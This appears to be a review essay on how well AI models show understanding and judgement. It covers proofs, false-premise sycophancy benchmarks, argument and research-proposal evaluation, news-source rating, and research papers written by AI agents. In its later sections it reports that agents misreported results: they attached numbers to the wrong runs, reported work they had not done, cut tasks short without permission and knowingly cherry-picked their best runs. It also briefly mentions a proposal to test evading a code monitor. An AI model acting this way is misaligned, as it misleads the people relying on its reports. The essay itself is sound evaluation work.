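The test is limited because it marks only final answers, and a single run leaves room for luck. Some specialists had also used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked. They also note that physicists normally do such calculations only after choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking about it. In the team's experience, agents are still poor at that earlier work.

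### Whether a new proof shows understanding

Models can't produce new results, such as the one on the unit distance problem, by remembering a finished proof. A more serious version of the imitation view is that models combine remembered pieces by trial and error, and something else picks out the combinations that work.

Search of that kind does make discoveries. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write many programs that might solve a problem. It keeps the best-scoring ones, has the model vary them, and repeats this thousands of times. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who tried it on 67 problems report that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36. Because a separate program does the scoring, the language model only needs to suggest something useful occasionally. Training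 by reward applies similar selection to the model itself, before the search begins. A defender of the imitation view can therefore explain discovery through search, training by reward, and approximate retrieval from a vast literature, without appealing to understanding.

The difficulty with this account is the number of possibilities. If a proof has 50 steps, with 20 sensible-looking choices at each, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. A proof checker helps only partly, because it rejects false steps but not true ones that lead nowhere. A system that finds such a proof in a few hours must be very good at choosing the next step. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by using a score that shows when it is getting closer, but an unfinished proof usually has no such score.

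As a critic might reply, the ability to choose may well be only statistical habit learned from millions of checked examples, but that would also be a fair description of much of a mathematician's intuition. Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Rubinstein describes a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which arose in a different part of mathematics. That meets a standard Tao set before anyone had seen the proof.

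The Riemann proof is nevertheless hard to use as evidence of what a model can do on its own, because Alpöge chose the direction and Lean could catch mistakes. One idea he attributes to Claude, in International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), is how long to make a certain chain of transformations. That is a real contribution, but without the rest of the exchange it is hard to know how well Claude understood why it would work. The October results, mostly from single prompts, are better evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician's guidance.

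Mathematicians usually mean more by understanding a proof than having found one. Someone who spends months on a theorem learns why some approaches fail, and so knows which steps of the final version matter. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. AI proofs often lack it. OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result took 49 pages, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later said he had condensed the argument to half a page. The paper contained the short argument but didn't separate it from the detail. Human first proofs can be just as clumsy, and Claude's part in shortening the Riemann proof suggests that models can do some of this simplifying. But when Lean confirms each cut, a model can shorten a proof without knowing which ideas are important.

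The most useful evidence on whether models can judge their own work is missing. The model that wrote the October papers tried more than 3,600 problems for which no result was reported. If it said that it had failed on those, models have largely overcome the worst fault that Petrov and colleagues found. If it instead wrote confident but wrong proofs that OpenAI's checks filtered out, the fault remains, and users without such checks are exposed to it. The prompt would have encouraged such proofs, because it told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, and it has published the internal reasoning for only ten of those it solved.

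The discoveries are strong evidence that models have general mathematical abilities that accounts like de Regt's count as understanding. They are much weaker evidence that a model can tell its good arguments from its bad ones when nothing else is checking them. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The physics results show that the skill extends at least to a neighbouring subject, but there too a specialist had already made sure that each question was properly posed and had an answer.

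## Judging premises, arguments and research proposals

Tests in mathematics and physics mostly use questions that somebody has already checked. People who bring a model a mistaken belief, a weak argument or a research plan often haven't checked it, and may want the model to do so. A program can't mark most of the model's judgements in these cases, so researchers compare them with errors they planted, experts' opinions or what happened when someone tried the idea.

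### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove that n² + n + 41 is always prime has a false premise. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested ten models on 504 requests to prove false statements. The problems came from 2025 school competitions, too recent for most of the models to have seen in training. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, used each problem's solution to write a false version. An olympiad medallist then made the wording more plausible and discarded versions that were too easy to recognise as false.

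One problem uses six points, the corners of a 10 × 10 square and two points inside it. Joining all six in different orders makes hexagons of different sizes, and the original task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas. The altered task is to prove that the difference is 40, but the areas are 89 and 45, so the difference is 44. Another alteration changes a single word. The original task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number, and the altered task is to prove the false claim that it has no such root.

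An answer counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and offered a proof of the false statement. GPT-5-mini classified each answer three times, and the majority label matched human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250.

| Model | False statements it "proved" | Original problems it solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 46.8% |
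| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false ones. But DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of the original problems and differed greatly in how often they accepted false ones, so checking a premise is evidently a somewhat separate skill from solving the problem.

GPT-5 accepted 38.9% of the false statements that needed a full proof. Its overall rate implies that it accepted only about 12% of those built on a problem with a definite final answer. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the area of a hexagon and compare it with the stated value, but a false general theorem has no number to check.

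Lack of ability explains part of the failure. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original and 21.5% when it could. The second figure is more troubling because in those cases GPT-5 could prove the true theorem but still offered a proof of a false version. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the rates were almost identical, at 43.2% and 42.4%.

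These percentages don't measure how often a model accepts an ordinary mistake, because the researchers kept only errors that were hard to notice. They also didn't test people on the false theorems. A student who reads "show that" in a competition normally assumes the statement is true and might spend hours trying to prove it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are far better at competition mathematics, so they should catch more of these errors, although DeepSeek's result is a reason not to assume this.

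Earlier tests mostly took school problems and added contradictory conditions or removed essential information. Petrov and colleagues report that leading models often accepted these flawed problems too. They consider such tests too easy, however, and the questions ambiguous. If a problem asks how many pieces of fruit a shop has but mentions only the apples, the best reply is to ask about the rest, whereas a false theorem can be refuted.

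A model can also wrongly reject a valid problem, as GPT-6 Astra did when it judged the two solvable physics problems impossible. A model that rejected every premise would never be sycophantic, so it matters that Petrov's group also measured how many of the original problems each model solved. They found that changing the instructions or training on examples of sycophancy reduced the behavior substantially, but neither eliminated it.

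### Judging arguments

On many questions in philosophy, or about the future of AI, there is little evidence and no practical way to check an answer, so people have to judge the arguments themselves. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls this conceptual reasoning. The index combines three tests of it.

In the largest part of the index, worth 60%, models rate arguments. The researchers collected 560 texts that each defend a position, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. The topics include philosophy, the risks of advanced AI and decision theory, which studies rational choice. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments using a detailed rubric, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to the human ratings.

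Relying so heavily on one person's ratings is a weakness. To check them, the researchers had four to six people independently rate about 50 of the arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Where several people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another more closely than models agreed with them. The ratings therefore reflect more than one person's taste, though researchers who work on the same questions may share blind spots.

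The second test, worth 20%, checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a model says there is a 30% chance that the major powers will sign a treaty limiting AI by 2035. In a separate conversation, it says there is a 40% chance that they will sign one by then and that it will last ten years. These answers can't both be right. If the treaty exists in only 30 of 100 equally likely futures, it can't exist and also last in 40 of them. In general, for any claims A and B,

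P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

A bettor could make money from these answers whatever happened. The bettor would pay the model 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the powers sign a treaty, and sell the model a ticket for 40 cents worth a dollar if they sign one and it lasts. That puts the bettor 10 cents ahead. If there is no treaty, neither ticket pays out. If the treaty lasts, the two payouts cancel, and if it is signed but collapses, only the model has to pay.

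The researchers generated nearly 14,000 tests like this, and the index uses the 567 they checked themselves. Failing one is clear evidence of a mistake, but passing is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that gave both treaty claims a 1% chance would be consistent but could still be badly wrong.

The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. They cover situations where someone can accurately predict what the model will do, or where the model deals with near copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

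A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers think that even a model that rated the arguments as well as possible would score only about 85 on that part. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Models have almost no room left to improve on the decision theory questions, so most of the remaining gap must come from rating arguments and staying consistent. Fable 5, which beats Opus 5 on many other tests, scored lower here.

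### Choosing between research proposals

Judging a research proposal also requires predicting its results, because a well-reasoned project can still find nothing useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One of them would measure whether a model trying to get harmful code past a monitor benefits from side effects it can observe, such as delays.

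Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart after the discussion and felt strongly confident in both scores. The scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

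Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs. The lowest score was about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to rank the models or even to distinguish most of them from guessing. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, there would be about an even chance that at least one would get 55 or more right, which is also 60%. The best evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky is that it scored only 48% when it did little reasoning and improved as it did more.

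Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on *TASTE*, although Baig and colleagues note that both models are among the best on general tests of agents. Skill at judging arguments may therefore not carry over to judging research proposals. One possible reason is that an argument's flaws can usually be found in its text, while the value of a research proposal depends on results that nobody has yet.

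Models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them, although both the models and the researchers had instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of those 18 right, fewer than guessing would usually get. It was apparently applying a standard of its own, and a model trained to follow instructions might well value a direct answer too highly.

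Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' preferences, but their explanations suggest that they often used a shortcut, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed many models' probabilities, by as much as 25 percentage points.

### Whether the researchers are right

Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, and rose further when the scores were far apart. *TASTE* includes only the unusual cases in which experts mostly agree, so it can't show that models are worse judges of a typical pair of proposals, because experts don't agree on which of those is better.

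On the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the researchers in *TASTE*, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is very little time to judge months of work. Also, nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

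*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI research proposals by what scientists did next. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared these with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This method avoids relying on a small panel's opinions, but it penalises good ideas that no one pursued. It also rewards predicting fashions in research, which is useful but different from knowing which projects deserve to succeed.

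### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by the results it produced on eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious instructions. The model under test chose experiments and interpreted the findings. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so the model under test couldn't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful processor for AI.

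At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting them. The best human attempt on each task set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The newest models often pass the expert's best score, which makes a direct comparison less informative, so the researchers compared these models with an earlier one, Opus 5, and multiplied the result by Opus 5's advantage over the experts.

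Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. This estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval went down to 0.76, so it may have been less efficient than the experts.

The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore recently improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

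The two tests can give such different results because they ask for different judgements.

| | *TASTE* | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Which of two proposals is better | Which experiment to run next |
| What it learns along the way | Nothing | The score after each submission |
| What counts as right | A researcher's preference | A better result on the task |
| Who chose the problem | The proposals differ in the problems they address | The test's designers |

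Feedback makes the most obvious difference. Suppose only one idea in five improves a system, and a researcher can't tell in advance which. After 20 quick experiments, they would have found about four improvements, because the scores would show which ideas worked. If they had to choose between two of those ideas without testing them, they would do no better than a coin toss. The experts in *TasteVal* had the same feedback, though, so Opus 5.5 must have chosen its experiments well or learned more from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to give quick results that are easy to verify.

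If researchers' preferences are a poor guide to which projects succeed, a model could judge proposals better than they do and still do badly on *TASTE*. Carrying out both proposals in some of the pairs would help to settle this, although with research about future AI systems it might take years before anyone could tell whether it was useful.

On LessWrong, *TASTE*'s creator distinguished research judgement where results are easy to verify from judgement where they are hard to verify, and was unsure how far skill in one carries over to the other. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar contrast from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally good at problems where progress was easy to check.

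### Rating news sources

A model that agrees with experts can also look like a better judge than it is, if it reaches their verdicts in a way that won't work elsewhere. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for this by giving six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asking whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings, which experts base on criteria such as accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

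The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each rejected about a third. Reliable right-wing sites were especially likely to be rejected. The researchers suspect that the training data links right-wing language with misinformation, so that models confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites.

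To find out what the models relied on, Loru and colleagues asked them for keywords that explained each rating. For reliable sites, the models often gave terms such as "local news", and for unreliable ones "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of politicians. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that models rely on associations between words. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and unreliable sites probably do contain more conspiracy theories. Testing whether a word influences the rating would require removing it from the page and having the model rate the site again.

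Gemini did nearly as well when it saw only a site's address as when it saw the homepage. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini's scores were even closer, at 0.77 and 0.79. Both models must have relied largely on what they had learned about the sites in training.

This would be a serious weakness when judging a new site, or an old one under new owners. But reputation is legitimate evidence, and people use it too. Someone who trusts a familiar newspaper doesn't normally reassess it from its homepage, which may not show whether the paper corrects its mistakes. The result shows that these models often didn't need the content, but not that they would ignore it if it contradicted the site's reputation. Putting a hoax site's articles under a respected newspaper's address would test that.

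Loru and colleagues also compared how agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 non-experts judged 27 Italian-language sites. Both groups chose five of six criteria for judging a site, ranked them, and then read the homepage and up to two articles. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to whether a site discloses its owners and funding, while people paid more attention to emotional language and the quality of the writing.

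The agents identified every unreliable site in this set but rejected many reliable ones. The people's ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The researchers point out that the agents' emphasis on ownership is also closer to how professional fact-checkers work. In this experiment, people relied more than the agents did on writing style, the kind of surface cue that critics say models depend on.

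### Epistemia and the question of process

Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry about what they call "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. They describe it as the feeling of knowing "without the labor of judgment". Suppose someone asks a model whether a health website is trustworthy and receives a confidently worded paragraph about its editorial standards. The paragraph may be right, but the person may feel that they have checked the site even if nobody has found out who wrote the articles or whether the claims are true.

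The idea is that the model produces a plausible verdict instead of checking, and that its users mistake the verdict for knowledge. The news experiment is evidence only about the first claim, because it didn't measure how anyone reacted to a model's ratings.

Even on the first claim, the researchers conclude more than their design can establish. Quattrociocchi says in Scientific American that models often match people's answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The experiment did find that agents and non-experts ranked some criteria differently. But when both ranked factual accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attributed the people's choice to understanding and analysis, and the agents' choice to associations between words. Since both made the same choice, the researchers based that distinction on their other evidence and on assumptions about how people and models work.

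Loru and colleagues also didn't directly compare the models' process with that of the experts whose verdicts the models matched. NewsGuard rates by known standards, but the researchers didn't observe its raters at work. The agents' criteria may not show how they reached a verdict either, since one agent ranked the criteria, others applied them and another gave the final verdict. The ranking may have had little effect on the result.

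All six models in the main experiment are now several generations old, but testing newer ones would not solve the larger problem. To show that a model and an expert use different methods, researchers need cases where those methods would give different answers, such as the hoax articles under a respected web address. They also need to let the model investigate. The agents in this study could read only a homepage and a couple of articles, so they could not look up a site's owner in a company register or compare its reporting with an independent source.

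## Scientific papers written by AI agents

A complete research project requires most of the judgements tested so far. The agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, run it, interpret the result and report all of this accurately. In 2026 several groups had agents carry out research projects from start to finish, then examined the results.

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

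*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 open problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. Each problem follows up on a paper by the scientist who contributed it, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and the scientists knew of no published solution. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before it fails. About half the problems, including this one, have no score to improve, so the agent must first work out what experiment would answer the question.

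The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of what the follow-up had to achieve. They could search the internet and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, software restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, or 135 in all.

Each paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity means that the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims, so that, for instance, every number in the paper comes from a logged result. Completeness means that the paper, code and records include everything needed to grade them. Sufficiency means that the work reaches the standard the scientist set in advance. Lee and colleagues broke each condition down into specific questions, and GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, answered them four times for each paper. For each condition,

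p = questions passed ÷ questions asked.

Strict grading requires p = 1, and a more lenient grading requires p ≥ 0.9.

Under strict grading, no paper met all three conditions. None was sufficient, only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity condition.

| Papers that passed, out of 15 | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
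| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lenient grading doesn't change the result much. An agent can't have more papers that meet all three conditions than its lowest count for any single condition. The maximum is therefore four papers for GPT-6 Astra, three for Opus 5.5, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the rest, so at most 8 of the 135 papers could have passed at 90%.

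The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the judge's released verdicts and gives typical examples, such as a paper reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeat runs when there were nine. Crude cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

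Many failures of completeness are weak evidence about the science. In 128 papers, the required records were inadequate, for example because the agent had not written a dated plan before its experiments. The failures of sufficiency are stronger evidence. They include 104 papers with inadequate analysis or explanation and 83 that missed the scientific targets.

Six of the nine agents never passed the integrity check, including Claude Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and Claude Fable 5, which did best on *TASTE*. Evidently, a model can be good at judging other people's arguments and proposals and still report its own work inaccurately. Working longer didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 19.5.

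### How far scientists agreed with the judge

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues gave each original author three anonymous papers written by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The original authors said whether each paper had met its goal, what a journal reviewer would criticise, and how its quality compared with their own paper. Lee's team then split these answers into separate points and compared them with the judge's verdicts.

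| Question to the scientists | Points they made | Share the grading questions covered | Judge's agreement on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the original in quality? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge did worst on the question that requires the most evaluation. In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had given the paper full credit because the paper compared its method with many earlier ones.

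This comparison starts from faults that scientists noticed, so it is weak evidence on whether the judge also fails papers for things a scientist would excuse. The scientists also weren't asked to check papers against their logs, which the integrity verdicts depend on. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 of them on integrity where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the judge. But both judges found the fewest integrity faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism by an OpenAI judge is unlikely to explain that ranking.

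### One wrong number, from file to paper

In one of the papers, the agent reports that its proposed method reached a fidelity of 0.9992. Fidelity measures how closely a computed quantum state matches the intended one, and 1 is a perfect match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the value 0.99920 in the agent's files, in an entry labelled "final_fid". That entry belongs to the baseline, the run the agent was supposed to compare its method against. The number came from a real experiment, but the agent attributed it to the wrong method.

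Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 papers by hand. The files supported 158 of them. Another 47 values appeared in the files only as something else, such as a result from a different run or a standard deviation that the paper reported as an error. The remaining 6 did not appear in the files. They conclude that when agents misreport a number, they usually attach a real number to the wrong result and seldom report one with no source.

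Their own data make that conclusion less certain. To test their method, they changed each of 1,351 reported numbers by seven in its last decimal place, which guaranteed it was wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. Invented numbers would therefore usually match something too, so the match rate of 89% (47 out of 53) is weak evidence of mix-ups. Stronger evidence is that only a few of the 47 numbers matched something unrelated, such as a timer. Most of the rest, like the fidelity example, matched the right kind of quantity from the wrong run.

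Searching the files for a number will not show whether the paper misattributed it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with its label in the file. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 results the program certified, but it missed about half of the results they could trace. The researchers also showed the evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted almost every correctly attributed number but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

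The program checked 99 of the papers and certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of the other agents'. GPT-6 Astra may have done well on integrity partly because it wrote less. Its checked papers had about 28 such numbers each, compared with about 236 for Opus 5, so it had far fewer chances to make a mistake. However, the program had finished checking only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

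### Two unpublished questions

The scientists in *Into the Unknown* chose the direction of research and stated what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of these decisions to the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables is suited to. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the result.

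The agents completed the engineering work. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. This impressed both graders, who also noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But they clearly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure from the logs.

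| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | The agents dropped promising ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative response to criticism | They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
| Failure to start again | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and kept its conclusion for the remaining days |
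| Poor sense of resources | Both left more than half of their money for model use unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers broke the nine-page limit |

The agent working on data tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The mistake is much the same as in the bogus proof about n² + n + 41.

The agents could have known that their papers were weak. Each had access to a separate reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the experts and, like them, called the personas data "hand-picked". But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and it usually returned a "weak reject" where the experts rejected the paper outright. The agents addressed only the small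 points. So a model may be able to state the right criticism without recognising how much it matters. The reviewer was never given a good paper, however, so it might have rejected anything.

The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes from its tests that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

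### Epoch AI's two tests

The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, though the agents claimed more than that in their write-ups.

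Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Suppose a new method has no effect, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will then be about 1.9 points above average, which looks like an improvement. Once Epoch AI removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed gain remained.

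Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. In February, AI had failed every one of his own tasks that an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over. The 65% is an average of partial credit, so it does not mean that a manager could use 65% of the reports as they stood. Similarly, in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the scientists' criteria but produced no paper that met them all.

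### Misjudging, losing track and misreporting

An AI agent can produce a bad paper in several ways. It may misjudge the problem, for instance by treating a weak test as decisive. It may lose track of its work and report experiments that it planned but never ran. Or it may misreport something it had recorded correctly. The finished papers can look alike, so readers need the agent's logs to tell which of these happened.

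There is good evidence that agents lose track of their work. In *Into the Unknown*, Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that all the runs were finished, but based the check on the incomplete schedule instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews, although four planned runs were missing. Nothing in this account suggests that the agent noticed the gap. Most of the misattributed numbers could have arisen similarly, though a wrong number in a paper doesn't by itself show whether the agent knew it was wrong.

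The agents' poor judgement mainly explains the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents honestly dropped their ambitious initial claims when the results were poor, but they did so on too little evidence. The set-up may have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. Helper agents did misstate results five times, but the main agent caught each mistake.

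Epoch AI's test is the clearest case of misreporting. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents' transcripts show that they knew they were choosing the best runs, yet they barely disclosed this in their write-ups. Training that rewards approval might encourage such misreporting, but the test wasn't designed to check whether it does.

Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 papers from *Into the Unknown*. They found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58, had carried on despite recognising a shortfall in 34, and had reduced the task without permission in 21. One of the 34 was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which noted that its method had missed a target and done worse than the old one on all three new materials, then wrote the paper and reported these failures in it. The 64 came from a pool of 105 papers, the number that seven agents would have written, so the records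 may be weaker evidence about the two newest models.

The logs suggest that the agents mostly misjudged or lost track, though in one test the misreporting looked deliberate. The kind of task may matter. Epoch AI's agents had to improve a score, which they could do immediately by selecting the best run, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to satisfy a reviewer who could object to weak evidence. But the two tests also used different models, and an agent's log doesn't always show why it acted as it did.

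### Small samples, strict standards and newer models

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders had already answered these questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Epoch AI used only one human method for comparison. *Into the Unknown* is larger, but each agent wrote only 15 papers. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to pass on integrity, a gap as large as 11 papers to 6 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

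Strict grading also requires a paper to pass every question, and the judge answered about 79 per paper, counting all three conditions. A paper with a 99% chance of passing each one independently would pass them all only 45% of the time, since 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.45. No human papers went through the same grading, and many would probably fail. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. The result that none of the 135 papers passed is therefore a poor measure of how far agents are from useful work. But strict grading doesn't fully explain the weaker agents' results. The six that never passed on integrity met only 54% to 67% of the integrity criteria, which suggests more than minor errors.

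Another objection is that these results depend on the agent software as well as the model. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account by two members of the Kirgis team, argues that keeping to a budget and deciding when work is good enough are largely jobs for that software. The software in that study, OpenClaw, also had a fault that forced 19 restarts, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers therefore repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, and again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. It did find a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. Better software might still help, but this failure isn't unique to OpenClaw.

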